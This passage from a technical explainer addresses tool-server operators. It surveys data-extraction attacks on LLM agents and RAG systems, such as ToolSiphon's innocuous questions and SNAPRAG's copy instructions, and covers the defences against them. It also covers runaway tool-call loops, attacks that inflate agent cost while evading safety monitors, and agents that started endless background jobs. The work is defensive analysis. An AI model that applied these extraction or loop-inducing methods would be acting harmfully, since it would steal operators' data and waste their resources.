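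Monitoring call frequency alone is weak protection against this kind of theft, because the bulk interface can move a great many records in very few requests. The intruders had also looked up the limits in advance, which Cloudflare believes helped them avoid detection, so a limit has to work even when the caller knows it. The copying was too fast for people to intervene. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the copying, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it.

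The incident is evidence about bulk interfaces, but it doesn't show how often models misuse them. An agent with the same credential could still have started the same job by mistake, without the days of preparation. The safest remedy is to allow bulk jobs only for credentials that need them. For example, a chatbot that takes messages from website visitors has no obvious need to export every support case.

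## Rebuilding a dataset from many small answers

Suppose the shop switches off its bulk interface and limits `search_customers` to twenty customers per call. A caller can no longer take the whole table in one request, but can still make many requests, remove the duplicates and combine the results to rebuild the dataset. This is extraction by accumulation, meaning bulk extraction through many calls that each return a small answer the operator would allow on its own.

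### Coverage and fidelity

Coverage is the share of a dataset's records that the caller has recovered, counting each record once. Someone who has 10,000 of the shop's 50,000 customer records has 20% coverage. Fidelity is how closely the recovered records match the originals. Researchers usually score it by both shared wording and similarity of meaning. They often measure shared wording with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts have in common, and they estimate similarity of meaning with a language model.

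How much fidelity matters depends on the data. A good paraphrase of a clinical guideline is nearly as useful as the original, but a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. A caller who reads the server's results directly gets exact copies, so measuring fidelity matters when an agent rewrites the records in its own words before the caller sees them.

### The smallest possible number of calls

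If a dataset has *n* records and each call returns at most *k* of them, copying the whole dataset takes at least *n*/*k* calls, rounded up. The shop's table has 50,000 records and each call returns at most 20, so a full copy takes at least 2,500 calls and half the table takes at least 1,250. Splitting the full copy evenly across ten credentials reduces each one's share to 250 calls but leaves the total unchanged.

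A paginated list tool lets any caller reach this minimum exactly. The caller asks for the first twenty customers, then the next twenty, and the server returns no customer twice. Data is harder to copy through a search tool without pagination, because different searches return some of the same records.

Database researchers worked on that problem long before language models could call tools, because search engines wanted to index data that websites showed only in reply to a search form. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Algorithms for Crawling a Hidden Database in the Web*, consider a form that returns every match if there are at most *k*, and otherwise returns *k* matches with a notice that more exist. Repeating a search may bring back the same *k* records every time, so a crawler has to vary the search. For a numeric field such as price, it can work like this:

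1. Search the whole price range.
2. If the server returns every match, that range is finished.
3. If more matches exist, cut the range in two and search each part in the same way.

Cutting each range in the middle wastes searches where prices bunch together. The improved method uses the records already returned to choose a cut that leaves at least *k*/4 records on each side. This produces at most 4*n*/*k* final pieces, and the crawler needs fewer than 8*n*/*k* searches, unless many records share the same price and it has to handle them separately. An agent needs no special software to narrow its searches. If it looks for a customer in Leeds and learns that there are more matches than it can see, it will probably do so by itself.

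Fields without an order, such as city or account type, are harder to crawl because a range of cities means nothing. When a form has at least two such fields and no numeric ones, the method needs at most

`(n/k) × Σ min(Uᵢ, n/k) + Σ Uᵢ`

searches, where *Uᵢ* is the number of possible values in field *i*. With 300 cities and five account types, the shop's bound comes to 762,805 searches, about 300 times the minimum. Sheng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on their bounds by more than a constant factor for the worst possible data.

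Real data is much easier to extract than the worst case. The team's test data included 69,768 car listings from Yahoo! Autos, whose form showed at most 1,000 results per search. The researchers ran the test on their own copy of the data, behind an imitation of the form, and recovered every listing in about 200 searches. The minimum possible was 70. An operator who counted on the worst case would greatly overestimate the protection. It is safer to assume that a competent crawler needs only a few times *n*/*k* calls.

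With 256 results per search, the crawler also recovered records at a roughly steady rate, so an operator who cuts off such a crawler halfway through its searches still loses about half the data.

Crawling can miss records that agree in every searchable field, and operators can use this to limit extraction. If there are more than *k* such records, the server can keep returning the same *k*, and no search will reach the rest. At 64 results per search, nobody could have recovered the whole Yahoo! dataset, because more than 64 listings were identical. Suppose the shop allowed searches only by city and always returned the same first twenty customers, with no further pages. A caller could then reach at most 6,000 of the 50,000 customers, twenty in each of 300 cities. However, the staff couldn't find the twenty-first customer in Leeds either, and adding a search by surname to help them would remove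 most of the protection.

A caller may also want only part of the table, such as the shop's 500 best customers, which lowers the minimum to 25 calls. *Digging Deeper into Deep Web Databases by Breaking Through the Top-k Barrier* (2012) studies how to get more of the top-ranked records than an interface displays.

### Totals that reveal individuals

Tools that return only totals are safer than tools that return records, but exact totals can still reveal individual records. Suppose three customers owe money and a tool gives the total debt of any pair. If the pairs owe £50, £60 and £70, the sum of £180 counts every customer twice, so all three together owe £90. Subtracting each pair's total from £90 gives the individual debts of £40, £30 and £20.

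By the same algebra, *n* suitably chosen exact totals determine *n* unknown amounts. A rule against totals for small groups doesn't prevent this. A caller can ask for the total spending of all customers in Leeds, then of all customers in Leeds except those born on a particular day, and subtract. If only one Leeds customer was born that day, the difference is what she spent. Rounding the totals or adding random noise makes such subtraction less reliable, but it also makes the totals less accurate for honest users.

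### ToolSiphon

An attacker who can only chat with somebody else's agent has a harder task than a crawler. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such an attacker can still recover. Its attack, ToolSiphon, sends ordinary-looking questions and reads the final answers. The attacker doesn't see the agent's instructions, the tool calls or the raw results, but does know roughly what the target tool is for, which the agent's public description often reveals.

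The team built agents with ten tools each: the target, two with related purposes and seven unrelated ones. The target tool gave access to 200 records from one of six datasets, which covered medical consultations, financial news, marketing emails, Pokémon, Chinese law and gender bias in search results. The tools used three kinds of search: by meaning, approximate database match and keyword. ToolSiphon asked 200 questions in each test.

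The attack recovered 74.3% of the records on average when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% without them. In the better-informed case, the recovered text scored 83.2% for wording and 90.2% for meaning. The best earlier method, given the same information, recovered 47.0% of the records and found little more after 50 to 70 questions. A language model judged which records counted as recovered. Checked against three experts' hand labels for 400 pairs of records, the evaluation identified 98.3% of the true recoveries and wrongly accepted 2.4% of the failures.

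A general question tends to fail because the agent may choose a different tool or, even with the right one, may shorten a detailed question to a vague search term that returns the same records as before. ToolSiphon addresses both problems by asking about things that only the target tool covers and by following up specific details from earlier answers, since the agent is likely to keep a name or technical term in its search. In tests on three of the datasets, coverage averaged 16.7% with neither technique and 68.7% with both. Following up details alone gave 56.7%, but much of what it collected was inaccurate or came from other tools. No single question looks suspicious, because people research unfamiliar subjects in much the same way.

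Two hundred questions are in theory more than enough to cover 200 records, since 100 would do if each answer drew on two new records. The team therefore enlarged the datasets and kept the number of questions at 200. Coverage stayed about the same up to 500 records, so the same number of questions recovered more records. It declined gradually at 700 and 1,000. The researchers attribute the decline to the limited amount each question can return. The *n*/*k* bound supports this explanation, because covering 1,000 records in 200 questions would require five new records from every answer.

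### Defences against ToolSiphon

The table shows coverage for three of the datasets where Zang and colleagues report it, and only the direction of the effect where they don't. The figures assume the better-informed attacker, except in the last row, which comes from runs without descriptions of the other tools.

| Defence | Where it acts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Medical 82%, emails 59%, law 74% |
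| Block words such as "copy" and "repeat" | User's question | Medical 77%, emails 58% |
| A language model judges the intent of each question | User's question | Reduced further, but extraction continues |
| Tell the agent to refuse extraction | Agent's instructions | Medical 58%, emails 42%, law 63% |
| Add noise to retrieved text | Search by meaning | Reduced, with a risk of worse answers |
| Block answers that overlap too much with the source | Agent's answer | Reduced, most clearly for medical records |
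| Check permission for every record | Tool's back end | None of the forbidden records, 69% of the permitted ones on average |

Telling the agent to refuse had the largest effect of the general defences, but ToolSiphon still extracted more than half of the medical and legal records. The team also set up private agents with a similar instruction on three commercial platforms (GPTs, Coze and Dify). ToolSiphon recovered data on all three, though its results were weaker for some datasets on GPTs.

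The tool server's operator controls permission checks, unlike most of these defences. To test them, the team randomly assigned the records to three membership levels and had the back end filter every search by the account's level. The attack recovered no records above its own level in any of the nine combinations tested. It recovered permitted records about as well as before, so permissions firmly limit which records an attacker can reach but do not hinder copying those records. Many published tools have no such checks.

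The operator also decides which arguments a tool accepts. Increasing the number of arguments to five or enforcing strict types reduced average coverage by about seven percentage points. This small benefit probably doesn't justify making a tool harder for honest agents to use.

### How other attacks compare

Most research on this kind of extraction concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection with the user's question and gives the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. These systems have no agent that chooses among tools or rewrites the question. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) attacked five such systems, each with 1,000 passages. They openly instructed the model to copy out whatever the search found, and chose each new query to be unlike the earlier ones. They counted a passage as recovered when its wording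 score exceeded 0.5.

The minimum in the table is *n*/*k* for half of the passages. Final coverage is the coverage after 2,000 queries for the first three collections and after 1,000 for the others.

| Collection | Passages per query | Minimum for half | Queries used for half | Final coverage | With moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 3 | 167 | 997 | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 100 | 942 | 68.5% | 50.7% |
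| Mixed subjects | 5 | 100 | 453 | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| COVID-19 research | 10 | 50 | 219 | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| Scientific papers | 10 | 50 | 208 | 96.9% | 96.3% |

SNAPRAG thus needed between four and nine times the minimum to get half of each collection, while the Yahoo! crawler recovered everything with less than three times the minimum. The difference probably comes from the type of search. Exact filters let a crawler divide the data into parts that don't overlap, and the crawler can use the notice that more matches exist to decide where to continue. Search by meaning offers neither, and it returns some passages repeatedly. Exact filters are better for honest users who know what they want, but they also make a tool's data easier to copy.

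A safety classifier built to catch harmful content doesn't reliably catch copying. The last column shows results with one that checked both the prompt and the answer. It blocked 40.8% of the queries to the Wikipedia system but only 1.2% of those to the collection of scientific papers. Half of the Wikipedia blocks had the label "hate", and the researchers suggest that the classifier was reacting to the passages' topics.

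The study also shows why coverage and fidelity need separate figures. RAGCrawler, an older attack that collects information without asking for exact wording, reached 84.1% of the scientific passages in 1,000 queries but reproduced only 0.5% closely enough to count. That may still be enough for an attacker who wants the facts rather than the exact text.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and four defences on medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries. Its retrieval score measures the share of retrieved records that were new, not the share of the dataset recovered, so ten searches without a repeat score 100% even if they reach only a hundredth of the data. The best attack averaged 60.9% and the worst 11.7%.

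The score helps estimate how many calls an attack needs. If a share *e* of all returned records is new, copying the dataset takes about *n*/(*k* × *e*) calls. For the shop, the minimum of 2,500 calls rises to about 4,100 when *e* is 60.9% and about 21,000 when it is 11.7%. These estimates are probably low, because repeats become more common as fewer uncopied records remain.

No defence in the benchmark gave complete protection. A language model that screened questions for bad intent stopped most attacks but not IKEA, an attack that asks natural-sounding questions and never tells the model to copy. The operator of a search tool could also set a similarity threshold, which discards weak matches. Strict thresholds reduced the success of nearly every attack to close to zero, but they also made the search miss much of what ordinary questions needed.

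IKEA's answers contained little of the original wording, with scores of 0.23% on Chinese medical data and 1.98% on Vietnamese. ToolSiphon's questions also look ordinary, but its wording score was 83.2%. This casts doubt on the trade-off that IKEA's scores suggest between avoiding notice and getting an exact copy. Part of the difference is probably due to measurement. Qi and colleagues compared each IKEA answer with all the retrieved records joined together, so a short answer scores badly even if it copies one record exactly. Zang and colleagues split the answers into separate records and compared each with its closest original. By their method, a version of IKEA adapted to agents scored about 50% for wording. The data and models differed too, but an operator shouldn't treat the benchmark's very low scores as evidence that natural-sounding questions are harmless.

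### A caller connected directly to the server

In all three studies, the attacker can only get data through a language model's answers. A caller connected directly to the tool server chooses the tool and its arguments and sees the raw results. No model can refuse the request or summarise or misquote the results, so defences in the agent's instructions or answers no longer apply. How much of the dataset the caller can recover depends on the search and the limits that the server enforces.

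Direct access to the retrieved passages may improve an attack less than expected. When Coşğun and colleagues gave SNAPRAG this access in a test on the mixed-subject collection, the number of queries needed to recover half of the collection fell only from 453 to 412. The model had already been copying passages so reliably that removing it made little difference. The gain would probably be larger against an agent that summarises or often picks the wrong tool.

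Direct callers are easier to identify in one respect, because their calls arrive under their own credential. When an attacker chats with someone else's agent, the tool server may receive all the agent's traffic under a single credential, which mixes the attacker's questions with those of honest users. If the operator blocks that credential, all the agent's users lose access.

### Telling a thorough reader from an extractor

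Heavy legitimate use can also recover a large part of a small dataset. Zang and colleagues asked the agent with the 200 medical records three sets of ordinary questions and measured coverage the same way they had for ToolSiphon.

| Source of the questions | 200 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Public health questions | 24% | 34% | 39% |
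| Expert medical questions | 41% | 45% | 53% |
| ToolSiphon | 82% | | |

The researchers conclude that ToolSiphon differs from ordinary use, and their fidelity scores support this. The first 200 expert questions scored 22% for wording and 53% for meaning, against 87% and 94% for ToolSiphon. Asking 1,000 expert questions hardly changed the scores. Someone who wanted to sell a copy of the collection would get much more from the attack than from expert questions.

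The difference in fidelity is far less useful to the operator of the tool server, because it arises when the agent turns records into an answer, after the server has already returned them in full. The expert questions recovered 82 records, so the server had almost certainly sent at least those 82, and perhaps others that the agent read but didn't use. Someone connected directly to the server would have had exact copies of them all.

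The rate of new records is a better signal, and an operator can measure it by listing the records each credential has received. An honest reader keeps returning to the same subjects, while an extractor deliberately moves to new ones. Going from 200 to 1,000 expert questions added only 24 records, or three per hundred extra questions, whereas ToolSiphon recovered 164 records with its 200 questions.

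That is only twice as many as the expert questions recovered, and honest users probably differ from one another by more than that. Some have good reason to read everything, such as a pharmacist who checks a whole set of guidelines for a withdrawn drug. An agent that serves a hospital ward may combine the questions of thirty people under one credential. An extractor who knows about the rule can repeat old searches to look more normal, but if half of the returned records have to be repeats, the copying takes twice as many calls.

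False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a server has 1,000 credentials, one of which belongs to an extractor, and a rule catches every extractor but also wrongly flags 2% of honest callers. The rule will flag about 21 credentials, 20 of which belong to honest callers. A person could reasonably review that list, but automatic blocking would be a poor choice because it would shut out mostly honest callers.

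A quota on distinct records, like the shop's 300 customers a day, works well only if honest users need a small part of the dataset. Normal work at the shop uses far fewer records than a full copy would, but there is very little difference for the 200 medical records. A limit low enough to stop ToolSiphon from recovering half of them would also have stopped the expert questions before they reached 1,000. For a collection that small, the operator's main protection is being careful about who gets access.

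## Calls that repeat without end

The shop's quota of 300 different customers a day does not stop an agent from looking up the same customer all day, because the count stays at one. Calls after the first return no new data, but each still uses computing capacity and may cost money.

A runaway loop is a series of tool calls that continues without progress towards the task and without an effective bound. An agent that stops after five useless calls isn't in a runaway loop, and neither is one that works through 5,000 invoices, since each call brings it nearer the end. A ten-step limit on a helper agent isn't an effective bound if the main agent can start the helper as often as it likes, because the total number of steps is still unlimited.

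### One trace with four explanations

Suppose the shop's server offers a monthly sales report, and its log contains these lines, all under one credential:

```
14:00:00  get_report {"month": "2026-11"}  error: report not available
14:00:30  get_report {"month": "2026-11"}  error: report not available
14:01:00  get_report {"month": "2026-11"}  error: report not available
14:01:30  get_report {"month": "2026-11"}  error: report not available
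```

Any of these could produce them:

- *Useful iteration.* The November figures don't balance. The agent is correcting invoices through another company's accounting server, and asks for the report after each correction to see whether it was the last one needed.
- *Polling.* The shop's system is compiling the report and will finish at 14:05. The agent checks every thirty seconds until then.
- *A bounded retry.* The application repeats a failed call up to five times and then tells the user that it failed.
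- *A runaway loop.* Nobody has started the November report and nobody is going to. The model reads "not available" as "not available yet", and nothing limits how often it may ask.

The operator can check none of this except whether a job to compile the report is running, and therefore whether waiting could work. That check doesn't show whether the calls are a bounded retry or a runaway loop.

Researchers usually have the agent's complete record, and even they use different tests. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give each step of a run a signature:

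`xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)`

Here `aₜ` is the tool call, `oₜ` is the result, and `κ` removes formatting differences. A step is a repeat if its signature occurred earlier in the run, so a repeated call that returns something new doesn't count. By this test, the second, third and fourth lines of the trace are repeats in all four cases, including the case where polling is about to succeed.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule, which government AI institutes from several countries used in a joint exercise. The rule flags an agent that calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments on three or more turns in a row. It would not flag the agent that corrects invoices, because that agent calls the accounting server between its repeated calls. But the shop's log doesn't contain the calls to the accounting server, so the rule would report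 a loop if applied to that log.

A third approach is to read the agent's source code. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, check whether any limit covers a path that can repeat. This distinguishes a bounded retry from a runaway loop, but the operator of a remote server doesn't have the agent's code.

### How an agent gets stuck

Changing a call's arguments can't fix some errors, such as when the shop's database has run out of disk space or the employee's account has no permission for reports. A model may still try another date format, then the name of the month, then the original call again. Seah and colleagues describe a run in which an agent tried to stop by calling a tool named `give_up`, explaining that the system wasn't responding to tool calls. On the next turn, it repeated both the explanation and the call.

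An empty result can have a similar effect without any error. Suppose an employee asks for a customer called Macdonald in Leeds, and the search returns nothing. The model may try "MacDonald", "McDonald" and the surname without the city. The first few attempts are sensible, because the customer may well be in the table under another spelling. But if there is no such customer, every search comes back empty, and the results give no sign of when to stop. A test that compares arguments won't detect the repetition, since every call is different.

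Sometimes an agent waits for a condition that can't come true. One of Chen and colleagues' agents had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. It failed to mark the server, so the search returned the same one three times. Checking for a condition can also prevent it from being met. If an agent has to wait until no customer record has changed for ten minutes, and each lookup updates a "last viewed" field, its own lookups keep restarting the wait.

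Two agents can keep replying to each other indefinitely even if every call succeeds. For example, a shop's agent thanks a supplier's agent for a delivery date, the supplier's agent confirms that it received the thanks, and each new message seems to need a reply. On each server, this looks like an ordinary series of messages read and sent.

A background job with no end condition is probably the hardest of these to notice. An agent asked to watch stock levels may schedule a job that checks them every minute, then tell its user that everything is ready and stop. The job keeps calling the server with the user's credential. A limit on the agent's steps does not stop these calls, because the agent has already finished.

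### How retries multiply

A retry is often the right response, since many failures are brief. Amazon Web Services' guidance *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) recommends a maximum number of retries or a maximum total time, after which the call fails. It also recommends lengthening the wait between retries and varying it at random, so that callers don't all retry at the same time.

The numbers grow quickly when several layers of software retry independently. Suppose a user asks for the November report while the database is down, and three layers each make up to four attempts (one original and three retries):

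1. The agent calls `get_report` four times.
2. For each of those calls, the client sends the request to the shop's server four times, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 requests.
3. For each request, the server's database library runs the query four times, which makes 16 × 4 = 64 queries.

The agent records four failed calls, the server logs 16, and the database receives 64. In general, the worst case is the product of the attempts at each layer, so a fourth layer with the same setting would raise it to 256.

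These figures assume that every attempt fails. If the database recovers, each layer stops at its first success, but the retries may prevent the recovery. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines a cascading failure as one that grows over time through positive feedback. Retries can supply that feedback, because failed queries to an overloaded database set off more queries, which add to the load.

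The problem gets worse when the client's time limit is shorter than the server's. If the server allows five seconds for each of its four attempts at a query, it needs 20 seconds to use them all. A client that waits only ten seconds will send the request again while the server is still working on the previous one.

The table shows how much each layer contributes when the database fails every time.

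| Attempts by the agent | Attempts by the client | Attempts by the server | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

AWS advises services lower in the stack to retry once or not at all and to leave other retries to the layers above. An operator can follow this advice alone and cut the 64 queries to 32 or 16. The advice works best, though, if the top layer limits its retries. A programmer can write that limit into a script, but a model decides after each error whether to call again. If the application sets no limit either, switching off the server's retries cuts the queries per agent call from 16 to four, but the agent can still make any number of calls.

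### How often models repeat calls

Repeated calls are common in tests, at least among smaller models with little memory of their earlier steps. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks from CodeGym, a benchmark that requires long series of tool calls. With its full history available, the agent repeated at least one call in 29.0% of runs. Many applications save space in long runs by replacing older steps with a summary. When the researchers did this each time the history passed 4,096 tokens, the share of runs with a repeated call rose to 57.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it rose to 64.7%.

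To test whether forgetting caused the repetition, the team reconstructed 300 histories and made two versions of each, one with the agent's latest call and its result and one without them. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record included and in 48.8% without it. Forgetting therefore explains much of the repetition but not all of it. In about a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call whose record was still in its context word for word.

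The summary thresholds in these tests are far smaller than the million-token context windows of current large models, so the percentages probably overstate how often a modern product repeats itself. Larger models can still loop, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models tested with and without summaries, but its rate was 2.9 times as high in runs where the application had shortened the history as in runs where it hadn't.

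Runs with repeats also failed more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs with repeats and 12% of those without, while Qwen3-8B failed 85% and 68%. An operator who sees many repeats is therefore often paying for runs that will fail. This doesn't prove that repeats cause failure, since a hard task can cause both.

Most of the repeats in this study were not runaway loops, but they were still wasteful. Runs of Qwen3-8B that looped contained 6.5 repeated calls on average. After the model was trained to prefer the step that had eventually ended a loop over the step that had continued it, the share of runs with a repeat fell from 57.3% to 6.1%. The average number of steps fell from 15 to fewer than five, while the agent solved about as many tasks as before (roughly a quarter). Apparently, two thirds of its earlier calls had been unnecessary.

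The operator can't train the model, and blocking repeated calls doesn't stop the model from proposing them. When the team blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, the untrained agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block.

In a joint exercise published in January 2026, Seah and colleagues tested two unnamed open models as agents on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Model F made the same call on three or more turns in a row in 12.4% of samples, and Model E did so in 28.9%.

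Model F also gave up more readily than Model E, abandoning about 40% of its failed runs on the standard settings, compared with fewer than 10% for Model E. On the harder benchmark, Model E used its whole allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures. Such persistence is expensive for whoever runs the tools, and doubling the allowance produced almost no extra solutions.

The environment was partly to blame, because some puzzles needed files or internet access that the agents couldn't get. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. These faults make the exercise a poor measure of the models' ability, but they may make it a better guide to how the models behave on real servers, which also have missing files and broken connections.

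A reminder from the application can end some loops. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses an open model to run a DNA-sequencing analysis. The model tended to repeat a tool call instead of finishing. When the application detected this, it reminded the model to write its summary. This happened 14 times in six sessions, and the loop stopped in 12 of them. The other two loops ran until they reached a maximum number of calls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reminder is worth having and that a hard limit is still needed.

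### Agent programs without a working limit

Tests on models show how often an agent repeats itself, but whether the repetition ever ends depends on the program around the model. In a July 2026 study, Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 agent projects written in Python, about 33 million lines of code, for paths that could call a model, a tool or another agent repeatedly with no effective limit. Their software reported 74 cases. Two of the researchers checked each one by hand, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

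| What can repeat without a limit | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retry after an error or a rejected answer | 17 |
| Tool calls that continue as long as the model asks for them | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| A workflow that leads back to an earlier step | 9 |
| A message that the program feeds back in as new input | 7 |
| Delegation to another agent, or repeated evaluation of a result | 5 |

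Most agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build these programs, already offer a maximum number of steps. Developers leave it out, set it to a value that has no effect, or apply it to a part of the program that doesn't contain the loop. Bisheng, an open-source project, keeps calling the model until a reply contains no tool call, so only the model's output can end the loop. When the model returns an empty reply, an example assistant published by Nvidia adds an instruction to give a real answer and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries.

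Both of these programs mainly repeat calls to the model, as happens in most of the failures. The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 failures could run up the bill for the model, while five could use up the rate limit of an outside tool. This kind of fault is therefore a greater threat to companies that run agents than to operators of tool servers, though one runaway agent is enough to cause an operator trouble.

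The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those scanned. The scan finds code that could repeat without end, but nobody observed these programs doing so, so the figure does not estimate how often agents loop. The scan covers only Python and eight frameworks, and it deliberately leaves out cases where the lack of progress depends on what the text means, such as the endless search for Macdonald. It also passes a program with a limit of 200 steps, although 200 pointless calls may be enough to cause trouble for the operator who receives them. When the researchers reviewed alerts from two other methods, they found seven more failures that their software had missed.

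### Agents that ran for days

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to start loops in agents that were running continuously, with chat accounts, email and control of their own machines. The two agents in these tests, Ash and Flux, used the open model Kimi K2.5. Both belonged to someone else, and the tester simply sent them requests over a chat service. There were four attempts:

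1. The tester asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, with growing pauses, and stopped.
2. The tester asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition, announced that the setup was complete, and left them running.
3. The tester asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but worked this out after about six minutes and ended the conversation.
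4. The tester asked each agent to answer whatever the other posted and to add a follow-up question. They were still going after at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens. Flux had also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The researchers set out to cause loops, so the results don't show how often agents fall into them by accident. The first and third attempts suggest that an agent can often find a reasonable place to stop. The second is more worrying for an operator because a request to monitor something is ordinary. When the tester asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop. It then offered to build a larger version without switching off the scripts it already had.

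The nine-day conversation used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so it would probably never have reached a limit on calls per minute. It is a borderline case of a runaway loop because the agents made some progress: they began to design a protocol for working together, though nobody had asked for one.

### Loops that an attacker causes

An attacker can exploit the same weakness from either side of the connection. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by the tool server on the agent that calls it. The server eventually returns the correct answer, but its messages first lead the agent through a series of unnecessary calls with very long arguments. The team tested the attack in a simulator on Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, a DeepSeek version of Llama, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air.

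The largest increase was 658-fold. On one of the two benchmarks, Mistral Large wrote an average of 87 tokens per query with an honest server and 57,255 with the malicious one, about as much text as Ash and Flux produced in nine days. The smallest increase for any model on either benchmark was about 65-fold. Model providers charge for output by the token, so the caller's bill for output would rise in proportion.

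The attack succeeded and the agent still completed the task in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark. A user who checks only the answer would therefore see nothing wrong. Safety monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The attacks slowed other work on the same computers to about half its normal speed. Limits on tokens or tool calls capped resource use, but the agents usually used most of what the limits allowed.

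A non-malicious server could probably cause a mild version of this by accident. If the shop's server required three confirmation calls before returning a report, every caller's model would have to write all three.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who is a customer. A company offers its customers an agent for a flat subscription and lets them add their own tools. The malicious customer adds a tool that reports whether a background process has finished, and words a request so that the agent waits for it to finish. The process never finishes because new updates keep arriving. Each time the agent checks, the tool correctly reports "pending", and the agent checks again.

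The table shows one task, in which the agent had to create a chat channel and post a message. The agents could take at most 200 steps.

| Model | Calls normally | Calls under attack | Reached the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 200 | Yes |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 5 | 200 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 6 | 201 | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 26 | No |

Sonnet 5 did much better than the others on this benchmark, but on a different one it went from 29 requests to more than 2,700, the largest increase in the study. Yu and colleagues selected the attacks and tasks and simulated the background process, so their figures show what is possible, not what a typical service should expect. In all the attacks, the agent still completed the customer's original task. Five commercial and open-source scanners found nothing suspicious in any of 22 tools built for the attack.

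The most useful part of the study for an operator is a set of control experiments with Qwen3.8-27B and a limit of 40 steps. They kept the tool and the request the same and changed only the background process. When the process had already finished, the agent checked once and stopped after five calls. When ten more updates arrived and then ceased, it made 37 calls and stopped normally. When the updates kept coming, it reached the 40-step limit. Whether the same behaviour was successful polling or a runaway loop depended only on whether the updates stopped.

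The researchers also tried a status tool that reported only on the updates that existed at the first check. The agent finished after 22 calls, although newer updates were still pending. An honest agent can stop once the status becomes "done", which may never happen if the tool keeps including new updates.

### Who pays, and what the log shows

The cost of a loop falls on different parties, and often not on whoever started it.

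| Case | Who pays for the model | Who pays for the tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| An honest agent gets stuck | The user or company that runs the agent | The server's operator, unless it charges for calls |
| A malicious server (Zhou and colleagues) | The caller | The attacker, who runs the server |
| A malicious customer (Yu and colleagues) | The company that offers the agent | The same company |
| Someone else's request (Shapira and colleagues) | The agent's owner | The owner and the services the agent uses |

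When an honest agent gets stuck, the operator's costs rise in step with the number of calls. If the shop pays an outside supplier a penny for each address lookup, an agent that makes one lookup a second costs it £864 a day. The cost of the model can rise faster, because the model reads the whole conversation again before each new call. If every call adds 500 tokens to the conversation, 200 calls require the model to read

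`500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 10,050,000 tokens`

in total, although the conversation itself is only 100,000 tokens long. Providers often charge less for text that the model has read before, which softens this a good deal. Over the tests in which Yu and colleagues compared their attack with others, it multiplied total tokens by a median of 8.7, but by only 1.6 on an estimate that largely discounts the repeated reading.

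A company that pays for its own model by the token has a good reason to find and stop loops, and the tool server's operator benefits without doing anything. With a flat subscription, the customer pays nothing extra when the agent keeps going, so the company that offers the agent has to look for loops itself. The operator of a free tool server is in much the same position.

The operator can rarely tell from the log which case it is. An employee who asks her assistant to wait for the November report and a customer who wants to waste the shop's money can both produce 200 identical `get_report` calls. In both cases the credential is valid, the arguments are correct and every answer is true. Even reading the customer's request might not reveal the attack, since Yu and colleagues' wording passed a review designed to catch such attacks. The four sources of harm are as hard to tell apart here as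 they were when the customer table was copied.

Even people with far more information can mistake prompted messages for a runaway loop. Shapira and colleagues designed their loop tests after an earlier incident in which two of their agents seemed to be answering each other without end. The owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been asking the agents every few messages to write more.

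## Limiting how often tools are called

An operator who can't tell a patient agent from a stuck one can still decide how many calls either may make. Four kinds of limit do this:

- A *rate limit* bounds how many calls a caller identity may make in a given time, such as 30 a minute.
- A *quota* bounds a running total over a long period, such as 2,000 calls or 300 different customers a day.
- A *concurrency limit* bounds how many calls may be in progress at once.
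- A *circuit breaker* refuses every call to a system behind the server while that system is failing, whoever is calling.

An agent that asks for the November report every thirty seconds makes only two calls a minute, which no sensible rate limit would stop. It makes 2,880 calls over a day, so the daily quota stops it. Neither limit helps much if each report takes ten minutes to compile, because a caller could start dozens before the first one finished.

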